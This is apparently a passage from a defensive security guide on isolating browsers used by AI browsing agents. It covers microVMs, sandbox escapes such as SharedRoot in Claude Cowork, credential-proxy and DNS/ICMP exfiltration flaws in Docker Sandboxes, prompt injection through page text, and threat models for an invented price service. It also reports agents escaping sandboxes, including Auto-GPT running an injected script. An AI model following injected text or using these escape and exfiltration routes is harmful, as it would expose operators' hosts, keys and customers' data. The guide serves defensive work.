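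Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. If the service in the earlier example started a new microVM for each of its 50,000 daily page loads, the starts would take at most about 1 hour 44 minutes a day in total across its servers. But Chromium and the guest operating system need much more memory than that, and the browser also takes time to start. A microVM also needs the processor's virtualisation features, which some rented cloud servers don't make available.

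A remote browser runs on a different machine from the agent, as in the Daytona setup. An attacker who takes over the browser would need stolen credentials, a network connection to other systems, or a flaw in the software that receives the browser's results to reach those systems. The attacker can still send the agent false results, because the agent has to receive output from the browser.

Each click and screenshot must also cross the network. If this added 50 milliseconds per command (an invented figure) and the agent needed 100 commands to compare the suppliers, the task would take five seconds longer, which is probably little compared with the time the model needs to choose 100 actions. A company that rents remote browsers must also trust the provider with the pages and logins that pass through them. If the provider runs many customers' browsers on one machine, it still needs containers,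 gVisor or microVMs to keep them apart.

### What providers use

Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools. For users' own computers, Anthropic offers a lighter sandbox that restricts file and network access but shares the host's kernel. Amazon's Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents, uses Firecracker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. @IT's Japanese report *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* explains that Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, gives each sandbox its own microVM.

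These products mainly run an agent's commands, and the agent's browser may run somewhere else. Claude Cowork runs shell commands in a VM, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* shows that Cowork fetches web pages on the user's device, outside the VM. Cowork's built-in browser is part of the desktop app, so the VM presumably wouldn't protect the computer from an exploit against that browser either.

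Willison complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is one attempt to compare these products. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as files, network and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer gets 1 if programs inside can ignore the restriction, 3 if the kernel enforces it permanently, and 4 if the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The project has scored 26 products, but TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all the scores come from the products' documentation and not from tests.

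### What a virtual machine shares with its host

A VM usually shares something with its host, such as a folder, so that people can get work in and out. If it shares too much, an attacker can reach the host without breaking the hypervisor.

Researchers at Accomplish AI found this problem in Claude Cowork on Macs and named it SharedRoot. They disclosed it on 23 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Each Cowork session had its own low-privilege account inside a Linux VM, with a seccomp filter, and users chose which folders to connect. But Cowork mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the VM with write access, in a location that only the guest's root account could open.

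An attacker therefore only needed to become root in the guest. The researchers did this with CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that edits network packets. The session's ordinary account could reach that code by creating user and network namespaces. The Hacker News reports that after the researchers connected one folder and sent one short message, the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac with no permission prompt. It had the logged-in user's rights, so it could have taken SSH keys and cloud credentials.

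The demonstration didn't start from a web page. An attacker who did would first have to get commands running in the VM, through injected text or a browser exploit.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people ran Cowork locally. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, although the same article describes the flaw as patched. The latest version of Cowork runs sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who chose local sessions remained exposed.

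The researchers recommended disabling user namespaces for ordinary accounts. They also recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the shared file system read-only. Disabling user namespaces could stop Chromium's sandbox from starting if a browser ran in the same VM. Sharing less avoids that conflict and would also help against the next kernel flaw. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that fixing kernel flaws one at a time isn't enough, because a guest kernel will nearly always have another of this kind.

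A shared file system can remove most of the protection a microVM adds. In the container example, which used invented probabilities, an attacker had about a 2.5% chance of getting past both the browser sandbox and the container. If both are inside a microVM and the attacker then has a 5% chance of breaking out of it, the chance of reaching the host falls to about 0.12%. If the guest's root account can change every file on the host through the shared file system, the chance may return to almost 2.5%.

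Docker Sandboxes had a smaller flaw of the same type. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes how a host directory the operator had attached as read-only remained writable through a second path. Even without a flaw, an attacker in the sandbox could change a build script and wait for the developer to run it, because the project folder is normally the same one the developer uses on the host. @IT notes that the --clone option avoids this by giving the agent its own copy.

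Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* concludes that a general-purpose VM is no longer enough to contain an AI agent with advanced hacking skills, although Firecracker is a considerably harder target.

### Turning off parts of the browser

An attacker can't exploit browser code that never runs. Li and Wang attribute about 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 to the graphics processor code and WebGL, which lets pages draw three-dimensional graphics, and another 23% to V8's compiler. They write that turning off both can remove nearly 40% of vulnerabilities.

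Disabling browser features could reduce risk by much less than the share of flaws it removes. Suppose an outdated browser has ten exploitable flaws and the operator's settings remove four. An attacker still needs only one of the remaining six. The settings help more when the browser is up to date, because an attacker may have only a single new flaw, and the feature it affects may be off.

Li and Wang also recommend turning off extensions, plugins, the PDF viewer and WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and which can reveal internal network addresses. They list a start-up switch for each feature, but some may not work in a given version of Chromium, because developers add and remove switches. Chromium generally ignores unrecognised switches without showing an error. The switch for V8's compiler, --jitless, is a V8 option, so it normally has to go through Chromium's --js-flags option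 and may do nothing on its own.

Similar features may also need to be turned off separately. For example, turning off only WebGL wouldn't remove Dawn, the component with one of the zero-days exploited in 2026, because Dawn supports WebGPU, a newer alternative to WebGL. Turning off the graphics processor may not turn off WebGL, because Chromium can sometimes draw the graphics in software.

The safest check is to test what a page can actually do. With WebGL off, a test page should fail to create a WebGL drawing surface. With the PDF viewer off, the browser shouldn't display a PDF. The operator should repeat these tests after each update.

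Some agents need the features that these switches remove. An agent might have to read a supplier's box prices in a PDF, and an agent built as an extension can't work with extensions off. Scripts run more slowly without V8's compiler, though Li and Wang don't measure by how much. An unusual set of missing features could also make the agent easier to recognise, which would help an attacker who uses cloaking.

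### Watching what the browser does

Li and Wang's open-source tool SEChrome restricts the browser from outside by intercepting its system calls and permitting only listed files, programs and network requests. If an exploit tries to open a file of access keys or start a shell, SEChrome should block the attempt and record it.

SEChrome has two modes, one using seccomp and the other using ptrace, a Linux feature that lets one program pause and inspect another. Li and Wang measured the slowdown on Chrome 143 with three standard benchmarks.

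| Benchmark | Seccomp mode | Ptrace mode |
|---|---|---|
| Speedometer (general performance) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark (graphics) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream (JavaScript and WebAssembly) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

The faster mode requires SYS_ADMIN, so an operator who avoids that capability has to use ptrace mode. If the browser's work took a third longer, a service that kept 30 servers fully busy would need about 10 more.

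Li and Wang also tested SEChrome against flaws in older versions of Chrome and report that it stopped every attack. They give results for five flaws, with identifiers from 2021 to 2024. In one case, they had turned off V8's optimising compiler, which contained the flaw, so the exploit failed before SEChrome's monitoring mattered. In the other four, an attacker could use only the files or commands on the approved list.

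These results are encouraging, but they are limited because the developers chose the attacks and ran the tests themselves. The results don't cover an attacker who knew about SEChrome and tried to get around it. SEChrome also can't stop an attacker from changing the prices that the browser returns, since this requires no forbidden file or program. Li and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with a kernel flaw might bypass it altogether.

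SEChrome probably adds the most protection when the browser sandbox is off or an attacker has escaped it, since a working sandbox already puts similar limits on the renderer.

### Starting each task with a fresh browser

An attacker who controls a long-lived browser can interfere with every later task. Li and Wang recommend giving each task its own browser and destroying it afterwards. If this is too expensive, they advise at least separating users and tasks with different security needs. They also recommend a read-only file system with a small temporary area in memory, so that an attacker can't store a program for later.

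Suppose one browser handles 200 tasks a day and a hostile page takes it over during the tenth. The attacker could tamper with the remaining 190. If each task ran in a fresh browser, the attacker would normally be limited to the tenth task. They could still steal that task's data or attack other systems before it ended, so an operator should also set a time limit for each task.

Deleting a session doesn't help if the attacker has already reached the host, and it may not remove changes to shared storage. Docker Sandboxes, for example, can share a store of agent "skills" (reusable instructions) between sandboxes. According to @IT, an attacker who changes a skill in one sandbox could affect the next sandbox that loads it. Saved browser profiles and download folders create a similar risk.

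A new session also inherits any tampering in the image it starts from. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* reports that some versions of Claude Cowork checked that their VM image was present and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had changed its contents. Because of this flaw, someone who could already run programs under the user's account could alter the image and have their code run each time the VM started.

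### Limiting the network

A browser that compares box prices needs the public internet but rarely needs the company's database. Li and Wang recommend putting browsers in a separate part of the network that can reach only the internet. The operator should then confirm that attempts to contact the database, other internal services and the cloud provider's metadata service from inside the browser's container all fail.

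A network rule is more reliable than a filter that checks an address before the browser opens it. The rule applies to the connection, so it still blocks access to the database after a redirect or DNS rebinding.

Even with internal addresses blocked, an attacker can still send stolen data to a server on the internet. Stricter egress filtering can prevent this by allowing connections only to approved sites, but then the agent can't search the open web for new suppliers. A company that needs those searches could use two agents, one that searches the open web without any logins and another that can sign in but visits only approved suppliers' sites.

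Even a short list of approved sites leaves gaps. Anthropic warns that code in a sandbox can send data to any site on the list. Anthropic's sandbox checks only the site name a program supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted connections. In domain fronting, a program names an approved site but uses the encrypted part of the request to reach another site on the same hosting service. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could detect this. But the browser would have to trust the proxy's certificate, and anyone who took over the proxy could read every page and password that passed through it.

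Some kinds of traffic may bypass the filter. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes how Docker Sandboxes checked web requests against its list but not DNS lookups, which find the numeric address for a domain name. An attacker could hide small amounts of stolen data in the names they looked up. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) covers a similar gap for ICMP, the protocol that the ping command uses. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP at first but didn't restore the block after Docker's background service restarted. Operators should therefore test their rules after restarts and updates too.

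The systems on the approved list can also have flaws. GitLab (2026) warns that this risk applies to any workload that runs code behind such a list, after an AI agent escaped its sandbox through a vulnerable proxy it was allowed to use.

Other filters check what a request would do. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a sandbox for browsing agents, built as a Chrome extension that intercepts requests to websites. A rule might let an agent buy from an online shop only if the total is under $50. The extension blocked prompt-injection attacks in a standard test set and added 7.25% to 15% to response times. Websites would have to publish a list of what each type of request does. The extension is useful against injected text, but its design assumes that the browser is trustworthy, so an operator can't rely on it after a browser exploit.

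### Keeping credentials elsewhere

An attacker who controls a browser can't copy a key that was never on the browser's machine. Anthropic recommends keeping keys in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds it before passing the request on. The proxy can also restrict where requests go and log them.

This works well for API keys but less well for website logins. When an agent signs in to a supplier's site, the browser normally receives a session cookie, and an attacker who takes over the right browser process can steal it. An operator can reduce the damage by giving the agent a separate account that can view trade prices but can't place orders.

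Docker Sandboxes lets programs inside the microVM use the developer's SSH keys but not read or copy them. As @IT explains, malicious code can still use the keys while the sandbox is running, although network rules limit which servers it can contact.

Cloud services may automatically give a session credentials. The security company BeyondTrust found two flaws in a helper for Amazon's Code Interpreter that could let a specially written package name run as a command. The command ran inside the Firecracker microVM, and the researchers didn't escape it. But if the customer had given the session a role with access to other Amazon services, the researchers could read the role's temporary credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A session that only opens web pages usually needs no such role. Amazon fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1, after BeyondTrust got around the first fix.

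Narrow permissions matter because an operator may have no time to cancel a stolen key. Two researchers at Stony Brook University put decoy keys in 300 public container images. In the first round, on Docker Hub, strangers used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). The strangers emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys but spent nothing with the restricted ones. These speeds don't apply to keys inside a private server, because the images were public, but operators should still keep keys out of browser images.

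A proxy protects keys only if it sends them to the right destination. Docker Sandboxes keeps real keys on the host and gives the agent a placeholder, which a proxy on the host replaces with the key as each request goes out. In late 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a flaw in this process, CVE-2026-136998, that could expose keys even if the microVM remained intact.

The flaw involved "kits", packaged settings for an agent that often come from outside developers. A kit names the services it needs and the addresses that should receive each key. The developer using the kit approves these once, and Docker Sandboxes records the decision. But when the proxy later sent a key, it checked only that the service had been approved. It took the address from the current version of the kit, so the kit's author could release an update that sent the key somewhere else.

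Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key. The first version of the kit could send the key only to Anthropic's address, and the second named Kennedy's test server. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the server received the key without a new prompt. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the approval. The log recorded a permitted connection but not that it carried a key.

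A hostile web page couldn't have exploited this flaw by itself, because the attacker needed control of a kit the developer had already approved. Kennedy tested only one of the 13 services that share the faulty code. No attacks were known when Docker released the fix. Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 out of 10 under the newest scoring system, while Docker gave it 5.6. The scores differ because only one includes the damage to the account that the stolen key opens, and that damage may be the largest loss.

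Version 0.55.0, from 30 November 2026, restricts keys to the approved addresses. PCQuest also advises developers to review their kits and replace any keys that might have leaked. Anyone who used an outside developer's kit with versions 0.43.0 to 0.54 may need to check the kit's past versions or their account's activity, because the sandbox's log wouldn't show a theft.

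## What should the threat model for a browsing agent contain?

A threat model is a written account of what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could get in, what defenses are in place and which risks the owner accepts. Every isolation design adds expense or slows the system, and the threat model helps the owner decide which designs are worth using. It also gives testers a list of claims to check against the running system.

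It makes sense to start the threat model with the assets, because an operator who starts with the defences may build a strong boundary around the browser and leave the database password inside it.

### An invented service

Suppose a company researches prices for 400 business customers. A customer enters a product, such as a thousand cardboard boxes, and a browsing agent compares suppliers. All the details are invented:

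- The service runs 5,000 tasks a day, and each task loads about ten pages.
- The company rents 20 virtual machines as hosts. Each runs ten containers, which the company restarts once a week.
- Each container has one browser, which handles several tasks at once for any customer.
- The agent can browse, sign in to suppliers' sites with logins that customers have provided, and submit a result. It has no shell.
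- The company updates the agent's browser every two weeks and runs it with Chromium's sandbox on.

### What is there to protect?

| Asset | Where it is | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' supplier logins and session cookies | Login store, and the browser during a task | See trade prices or place orders |
| Customers' tasks and results | Browser and job database | Learn what a customer is buying, or change the prices it sees |
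| The company's own keys | Environment variables and the hosts' cloud accounts | Run up bills or enter other systems |
| Internal network | Same network segment as the browsers | Reach the job database, with all 400 customers' records |
| Hosts | Rented virtual machines | Watch every task on the machine and attack others from it |
| Logs and screenshots | Log server | Read data copied from any of the other assets |

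Operators can easily forget the last row, leaks through logs, which Mudryi and colleagues rate as Critical. In their example, the agent fills in a card number on a banking site, and every engineer with access to the monitoring system can view a screenshot taken afterward.

The company should also work out how many customers an attacker could affect from one container or one host, which depends on how the company distributes tasks. Each customer runs an average of 12.5 tasks a day. If the company assigns each task to a random host, the chance that a given customer has at least one task on a particular host in a day is 1 − (19/20)^12.5, or about 47%. The table applies the same formula to containers and to a full week.

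| What the attacker controls | Customers exposed in a day | Customers exposed in a week |
|---|---|---|
| One container, random assignment | 24 | 142 |
| One host, random assignment | 189 | 395 |
| One container, each customer always on the same one | 2 | 2 |
| One host, each customer always on the same one | 20 | 20 |

If the company assigns tasks to its 20 hosts at random, an attacker who controls one host for a week sees tasks from nearly every customer. The company can cut this to 20 customers by changing how it assigns tasks, with no new isolation software. This wastes some capacity because one host may be busy while another is idle.

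### Who might attack, and where can their pages enter?

The company considers three attackers. The first has a published exploit that targets an old browser and costs at most a few thousand dollars. The second is a well-funded group with a zero-day for every stage of the exploit chain. The third has no exploits and can only post text where an agent may read it.

The first two can sign up as customers and submit the address of their own page. The company leaves dishonest employees and tampered software downloads to separate threat models, and documents this exclusion.

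Next, the company lists every feature that loads a page or part of one.

| Feature | Who chooses the address | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent | The model, from search results, links and customers' requests | Up to two weeks old, sandbox on |
| Screenshots for reports | Automatic, for every price the agent quotes | Eight months old, sandbox off |
| Link previews in the customer's account | Any customer | Eight months old, sandbox off |
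| Nightly check for changed prices | Automatic, from saved addresses | Eight months old, sandbox off |
| PDF reports | Fixed template, with images from suppliers' pages | Eight months old, sandbox off |

A different team built the last four features and hasn't updated their shared browser image since. Li and Wang begin their checklist for security managers by asking how many places in a system use server-side browsers, including ones that aren't obvious. They also mention features that preload pages to speed up later requests.

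An inventory based on interviews will probably miss something. The company can check the inventory by submitting a different test address through each feature and recording which addresses receive visits, as Musch and colleagues did across the web. The company should keep the test server running for several weeks, because the hidden indexing system that Li and Wang found took three days to visit.

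### What happens when each boundary fails?

For each boundary, the company records what would happen if the boundary failed, what would limit the harm, how the company would notice the failure and how it tests the control.

| Boundary | If it fails | What limits the harm | Sign of failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the user's request and the page's text | The agent follows the attacker's instructions | No shell, and supplier accounts that can't place orders | Visits to sites unrelated to the task | Put harmless instructions on test pages |
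| Browser sandbox | The attacker controls the browser and every session in it | Few customers per container, and no company keys inside | An unexpected program starts, or one address crashes several browsers | Inspect the restrictions on running renderers |
| Container | The attacker controls the host and its ten containers | Few customers per host, and a cloud account with minimal rights | Someone uses a decoy key, or a host program changes | Run a test program as the browser's user and try to read host files |
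| Network rules | The attacker reaches the job database | A database login that opens only one task's records | The database logs a connection from a browser | Try every forbidden address from inside the container |
| Login store | The attacker gets customers' supplier logins | Accounts that can't place orders, and passwords the company can change quickly | Sign-ins from unfamiliar places | Ask for another customer's login and confirm the refusal |

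The table omits the V8 sandbox because the company can do little about it except update Chromium. The threat model assumes that an attacker will sometimes control a renderer without anybody noticing.

These tests don't need a real exploit, because the tester starts with the access an attacker would have after breaking the previous boundary and tries to go further. This can reveal a writable mount or a missing network rule, but not an unknown kernel flaw.

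A test should also try to get around the control. Browser Use, the open-source agent that Mudryi and colleagues examined, let developers list the sites it could visit. Web addresses can include a user name and password before the site's name, and the agent compared the user name, not the site's name, with the list. An attacker could therefore use an approved site's name as the user name in an address that led to a service on the agent's own machine. The agent would have passed a test that used only ordinary addresses. Version 0.1.45 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-47241.

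### How would anyone notice?

Failed exploits often crash the browser, so crashes are a useful early sign of an attack. The company should record which page was open at each crash. A single crash is weak evidence of an attack, but if the same address crashes browsers in three unrelated tasks, somebody should investigate it.

Unexpected programs are another sign of compromise. A browser container normally runs Chromium and a few helpers, so a shell or download tool there should trigger an immediate alert. The company can also leave a decoy key, which no legitimate program uses, on each host. Guidance for AI developers from three US agencies recommends similar "canaries" to detect agents that have gone out of bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The decoy detects a human attacker equally well if they try to use it.

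Signs of injected text appear in the agent's actions. Mudryi and colleagues suggest pausing an agent that takes several risky actions in a row, such as downloading a file, running code and sending data out. The price service could pause any task that tries to sign in to a site the customer didn't name.

An attacker who controls the host can also falsify its logs, so each host should immediately send its records to another machine that lets hosts add records but not change or delete them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly includes a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter in its design principles for agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Mudryi and colleagues also warn that a page can delay other alerts by generating thousands of error messages a second. Limiting the log volume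 for each task would prevent that.

A careful attacker may trigger none of these alarms. They could read session cookies from memory without starting a program, touching the decoy or crashing anything. The company therefore can't rely on detection to limit how long an attacker stays, and needs to replace its hosts regularly even when nothing looks wrong.

### Assumptions and accepted risks

Each assumption in the threat model needs a person responsible for it and a way to find out if it stops being true. The company makes four:

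- The cloud provider keeps the company's virtual machines separate from those of other tenants.
- The supplier accounts really can't place orders. The company tries to place one every month.
- All browsers come from the same updated image. The inventory has just shown that this is false.
- The model will sometimes follow injected text.

Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of risks for applications built on language models, likewise recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can access and do. His advice appears in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the open community that publishes the list.

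The company can't remove every risk. For example, a supplier can show the agent a false price on its own page, and no browser defence will prevent that. The company accepts this risk and includes a link to the source with each price so that customers can check it. It also accepts that its browsers will lack the newest fixes for a few days after each Chrome release, and that a group with a zero-day for every stage of the exploit chain could probably take over a host. The threat model lists each accepted risk with the manager who agreed to it and a date for reviewing the decision.

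### Three attackers in the shared containers

The attacker with an N-day opens a trial account and submits a page that looks like a supplier's price list. Their exploit uses a flaw that Google fixed seven months ago. The agent's browser has the fix, so the exploit fails and the agent copies down a price. The screenshot feature then opens the same address in its eight-month-old browser, where the exploit works.

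That browser has no sandbox, so the attacker can now run programs in its container. They find the database password in an environment variable. The network allows connections to the database, so they copy the records of all 400 customers without leaving the container. Even the best available protection against container escapes would not prevent this loss.

The easiest repair is to take the screenshot in the agent's own browser while the page is open and shut down the old screenshot tool. The company must also update or replace the other three features that use the old image. Removing the password and blocking the connection would limit the damage if another old browser turned up.

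The group with zero-days wants to know what one customer, a defence manufacturer, is buying. The group buys advertising space on a site where the manufacturer's agent is likely to search. It takes over the renderer and then uses a kernel flaw to escape both the browser sandbox and the container.

From the host, the group can watch the manufacturer's tasks and, with random assignment, those of 188 other customers by the end of the first day. A separate host for the manufacturer would protect the others, but the group would still see the manufacturer's tasks. If the network rules are on the host, the group can delete them, so the company should enforce them in the cloud provider's firewall, using an account that the host can't control. If the company also replaces every host daily, the group has to repeat the attack each day to keep its access, and each repetition gives somebody another chance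 to capture the exploit.

The attacker who uses only text posts a review on a supplier's page, claiming that the listed price for boxes is out of date and giving a much higher one. If the agent believes the review, the customer may choose a more expensive supplier. Other text might make the agent leak details of the customer's order through a web address, and stronger isolation wouldn't stop either attack.

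This attacker can't take over the host unless the company gives the agent a shell, perhaps to produce spreadsheets. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which a web page contained instructions for Auto-GPT, an early agent, to download and run a script. Auto-GPT did so inside a Docker container, and the script escaped to the host through a configuration mistake. The company should therefore review its threat model whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

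### After the move to microVMs

Suppose the company now starts a new microVM for each task and deletes it afterwards. Each microVM contains one browser and only the supplier logins its task needs.

The group with zero-days now sees only one task unless it also escapes the microVM. The defence manufacturer benefits less than the other customers, because the group can attack each of the manufacturer's tasks separately.

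If the company moves only the agent and leaves the screenshot tool where it was, the attacker with the N-day would still get the database password in the same way. The text-only attacker is also unaffected, because the agent reads the same reviews and has the same tools.

The threat model has to cover the components that the new design adds. One program now starts every microVM and gives each its logins, so an attacker who controlled that program could reach every customer. All the microVMs start from one image, and any folder they share with the host could let an attacker bypass the microVM's boundary.

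Deleting the microVM also deletes evidence. If an alert arrives during a task, the company should disconnect the microVM and save a copy of its memory and disk before deleting it. An alert may also arrive after the microVM has been deleted, so the logs on the other machine have to contain enough to reconstruct what happened.

### Why the same threat gets different ratings

Mudryi and colleagues rate container breakout as Medium. They base each rating on how likely the attack is in a typical browsing-agent environment and how much harm it could do, and they acknowledge that the same threat may score very differently in a particular deployment. The table compares some of their ratings with ones the invented company might choose.

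| Threat | Mudryi and colleagues | Shared containers | One microVM per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container breakout | Medium | High | Low |
| Sandbox rules too loose | High | High | Medium |
| Browser's debugging port exposed | Low | High | Low |
| Login store compromised | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Critical | Medium | Medium |

Container breakout is rated High in the shared design because one host handles many customers' tasks. In the new design, an attacker who defeats the guest kernel gets access to only one task. An exposed debugging port is also more dangerous in the shared design. If containers on the same host can connect to one another, an attacker in one could use the port to read another customer's sessions, but a microVM with a single task and no network path to its neighbours has little to expose. Prompt injection is rated only Medium because the agent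 has no shell and can't place orders. Critical would be reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account.

A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the design matters for container breakout. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker gets from a page through the kernel and stays for a week. With shared containers and random assignment, this exposes 395 customers, or an average of 7.9 a year. With microVMs, the same attack exposes one customer. If 5% of such attackers also break out of the microVM and stay on the host for a week, the average is 0.02 × 1 + 0.001 × 395, or about 0.4 customers a year. The average doesn't reflect the worst case, so a company that couldn't survive exposing nearly all its customers might still rate a microVM escape as High.

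Rating threats separately can also hide how one leads to another. Mudryi and colleagues rate a compromised credential store as Critical. They note that operators often keep the store as ordinary files inside the browser's container, so a single escape from the browser sandbox exposes every secret. In that deployment, the escape deserves a Critical rating too.

The paper's example of container breakout also leaves out a step. In the example, a page escapes Chrome's sandbox and writes a login key into the root account's folder, which gives the attacker access to the host. In an ordinary container, that folder belongs to the container, so the attacker would still have to escape the container. The example works if the browser runs directly on the host or if the operator has mounted the host's folder in the container. The paper's likelihood estimates date from May 2025, before the Linux kernel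 flaws of 2026 and before AI made exploits much cheaper.

### What the published frameworks cover

The threat model by Mudryi and colleagues fits this problem most closely. It uses the MAESTRO framework, which divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, the data it reads and the infrastructure it runs on. Threats to the infrastructure layer include container breakout, loose sandbox rules, tampered images and exposed debugging ports. Mudryi and colleagues also describe how an attack can move between layers, from injected text to a browser exploit and then to stolen keys.

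MITRE, a research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Escape to Host* covers escapes from containers and virtual machines but doesn't mention browser exploits. Its example is an attacker who changes an agent's settings so that the agent's tools run on the host. PromptRiskDB's *Escape to Host*, a third-party copy with extra details, lists the technique as demonstrated and cites the OpenClaw attack, in which a web page used a stolen token to make this kind of change. It links the entry to no defences. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for computer systems in general, has a broader entry. According to PromptRiskDB's copy, the ATT&CK entry includes escapes from a virtual machine to the hypervisor and attacks on neighbouring workloads, which the price service's operator needs to consider after the move to microVMs.

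Another ATLAS entry, MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, does name AI-driven browsers. It warns that whoever controls the agent's behaviour gains the agent's access. This describes the text-only attacker well, but an attacker with an exploit may gain more access than the agent had.

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has no category for browser or container flaws. Prompt injection is first and excessive agency (giving a system more power than it needs) is third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's separate list for agents includes unexpected code execution, for which Sotiropoulos gives the Auto-GPT attack as the example. Both lists are useful for finding what a text-only attacker could do, but an operator who used only these lists could miss an eight-month-old browser.

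Government guidance for agents is less complete. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, which US federal agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since September 2026. NIST plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, but by 20 October it had published a detailed outline only for predictive AI. *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and five partner agencies abroad, covers the security of agents more broadly, including the parts and connections they depend on.

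The incident guidance that recommends canaries comes from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and applies mainly to organisations that train and test AI agents. It covers incidents in which the agent itself exceeds its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as one the attacker instructed, so it doesn't count as the main cause of such an incident. All three attackers on the price service therefore fall under ordinary cybersecurity rules. The guidance's technical advice, which includes single-use machines and a strict list of reachable addresses, would still help. NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response for attacks on AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

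### Requirements that someone can measure

A requirement such as "keep the browser up to date" is too vague to test, so the price service sets limits that a program can check. These limits are invented starting points for the microVM design, and another operator might need different ones.

| Requirement | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Browser patch age | 72 hours after a stable Chrome release, or 24 if attackers are using the flaw | Compare the version in every running browser with the latest release |
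| Kernel patch age | 48 hours after a fix for a serious flaw, for both hosts and guests | Read the version of the running kernel, not the one on disk |
| Browser sandbox | On in every microVM before it receives a task | Inspect a live renderer at start-up, and delete the microVM if its restrictions are missing |
| Session lifetime | 30 minutes for a task and 24 hours for a host | Alert on anything older |
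| Reachable addresses | Public websites only, through a monitored gateway | At start-up, try the database, the metadata service and a neighbouring microVM, and confirm that all three attempts fail |
| Credential revocation | One hour for everything a host could use | Time a practice run every three months |

The patch limits apply to all the company's browsers, including those used for previews and reports. Patching is complete only when the last browser running the old version has closed. Even with these limits, browsers can be attacked before a fix is available. In the BlueMoon attacks, attackers were using the exploit six days before the fix reached Chrome's stable version. The kernel limit is short because Microsoft warned of a working exploit for Copy Fail two days after the flaw became public.

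The start-up checks should block the task if they can't run. Otherwise a fault in the checking program would let unsandboxed browsers into service without anyone noticing.

### When a host may be compromised

Saul (2026), who leads the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, recommends listing every account and key a system uses before an incident, and deciding what can be isolated without stopping the business. The price service can keep running without one host because the other 19 can take over its tasks, so the engineer on duty may remove a host without asking anyone.

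Disconnecting the host may not be enough. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that a compromised agent may be able to act through other connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An attacker who has copied a key can likewise use it from another computer. The company's plan has six steps:

1. Stop sending tasks to the host and block its network connections at the cloud provider's firewall.
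2. Save copies of its memory and disk. Memory matters because a flaw such as Copy Fail can alter a program there without changing the file on disk.
3. Revoke every credential the host could have used since it started, including the model provider's key, the host's cloud account and customers' supplier logins. End the open supplier sessions too, because changing a password doesn't always do so.
4. Delete the host and build a new one from a trusted image with current fixes. Don't try to clean the old one, and issue new credentials only to the replacement.
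5. Find every customer whose tasks ran on the host, tell them what may have leaked and check their prices again from another machine.
6. Before accepting new tasks, confirm that the logs, alerts, network rules and shutdown controls work. The three US agencies recommend similar checks before anyone restarts an agent.

Steps 1 and 3 should overlap, since an attacker who loses the connection will know someone has noticed and may use any stolen keys at once. If the company can't tell when the attack began, it has to assume the attack began when the host started. With hosts that last 24 hours and tasks assigned at random, the company would have to contact about 189 customers. If each customer always used the same host, it would have to contact only 20.
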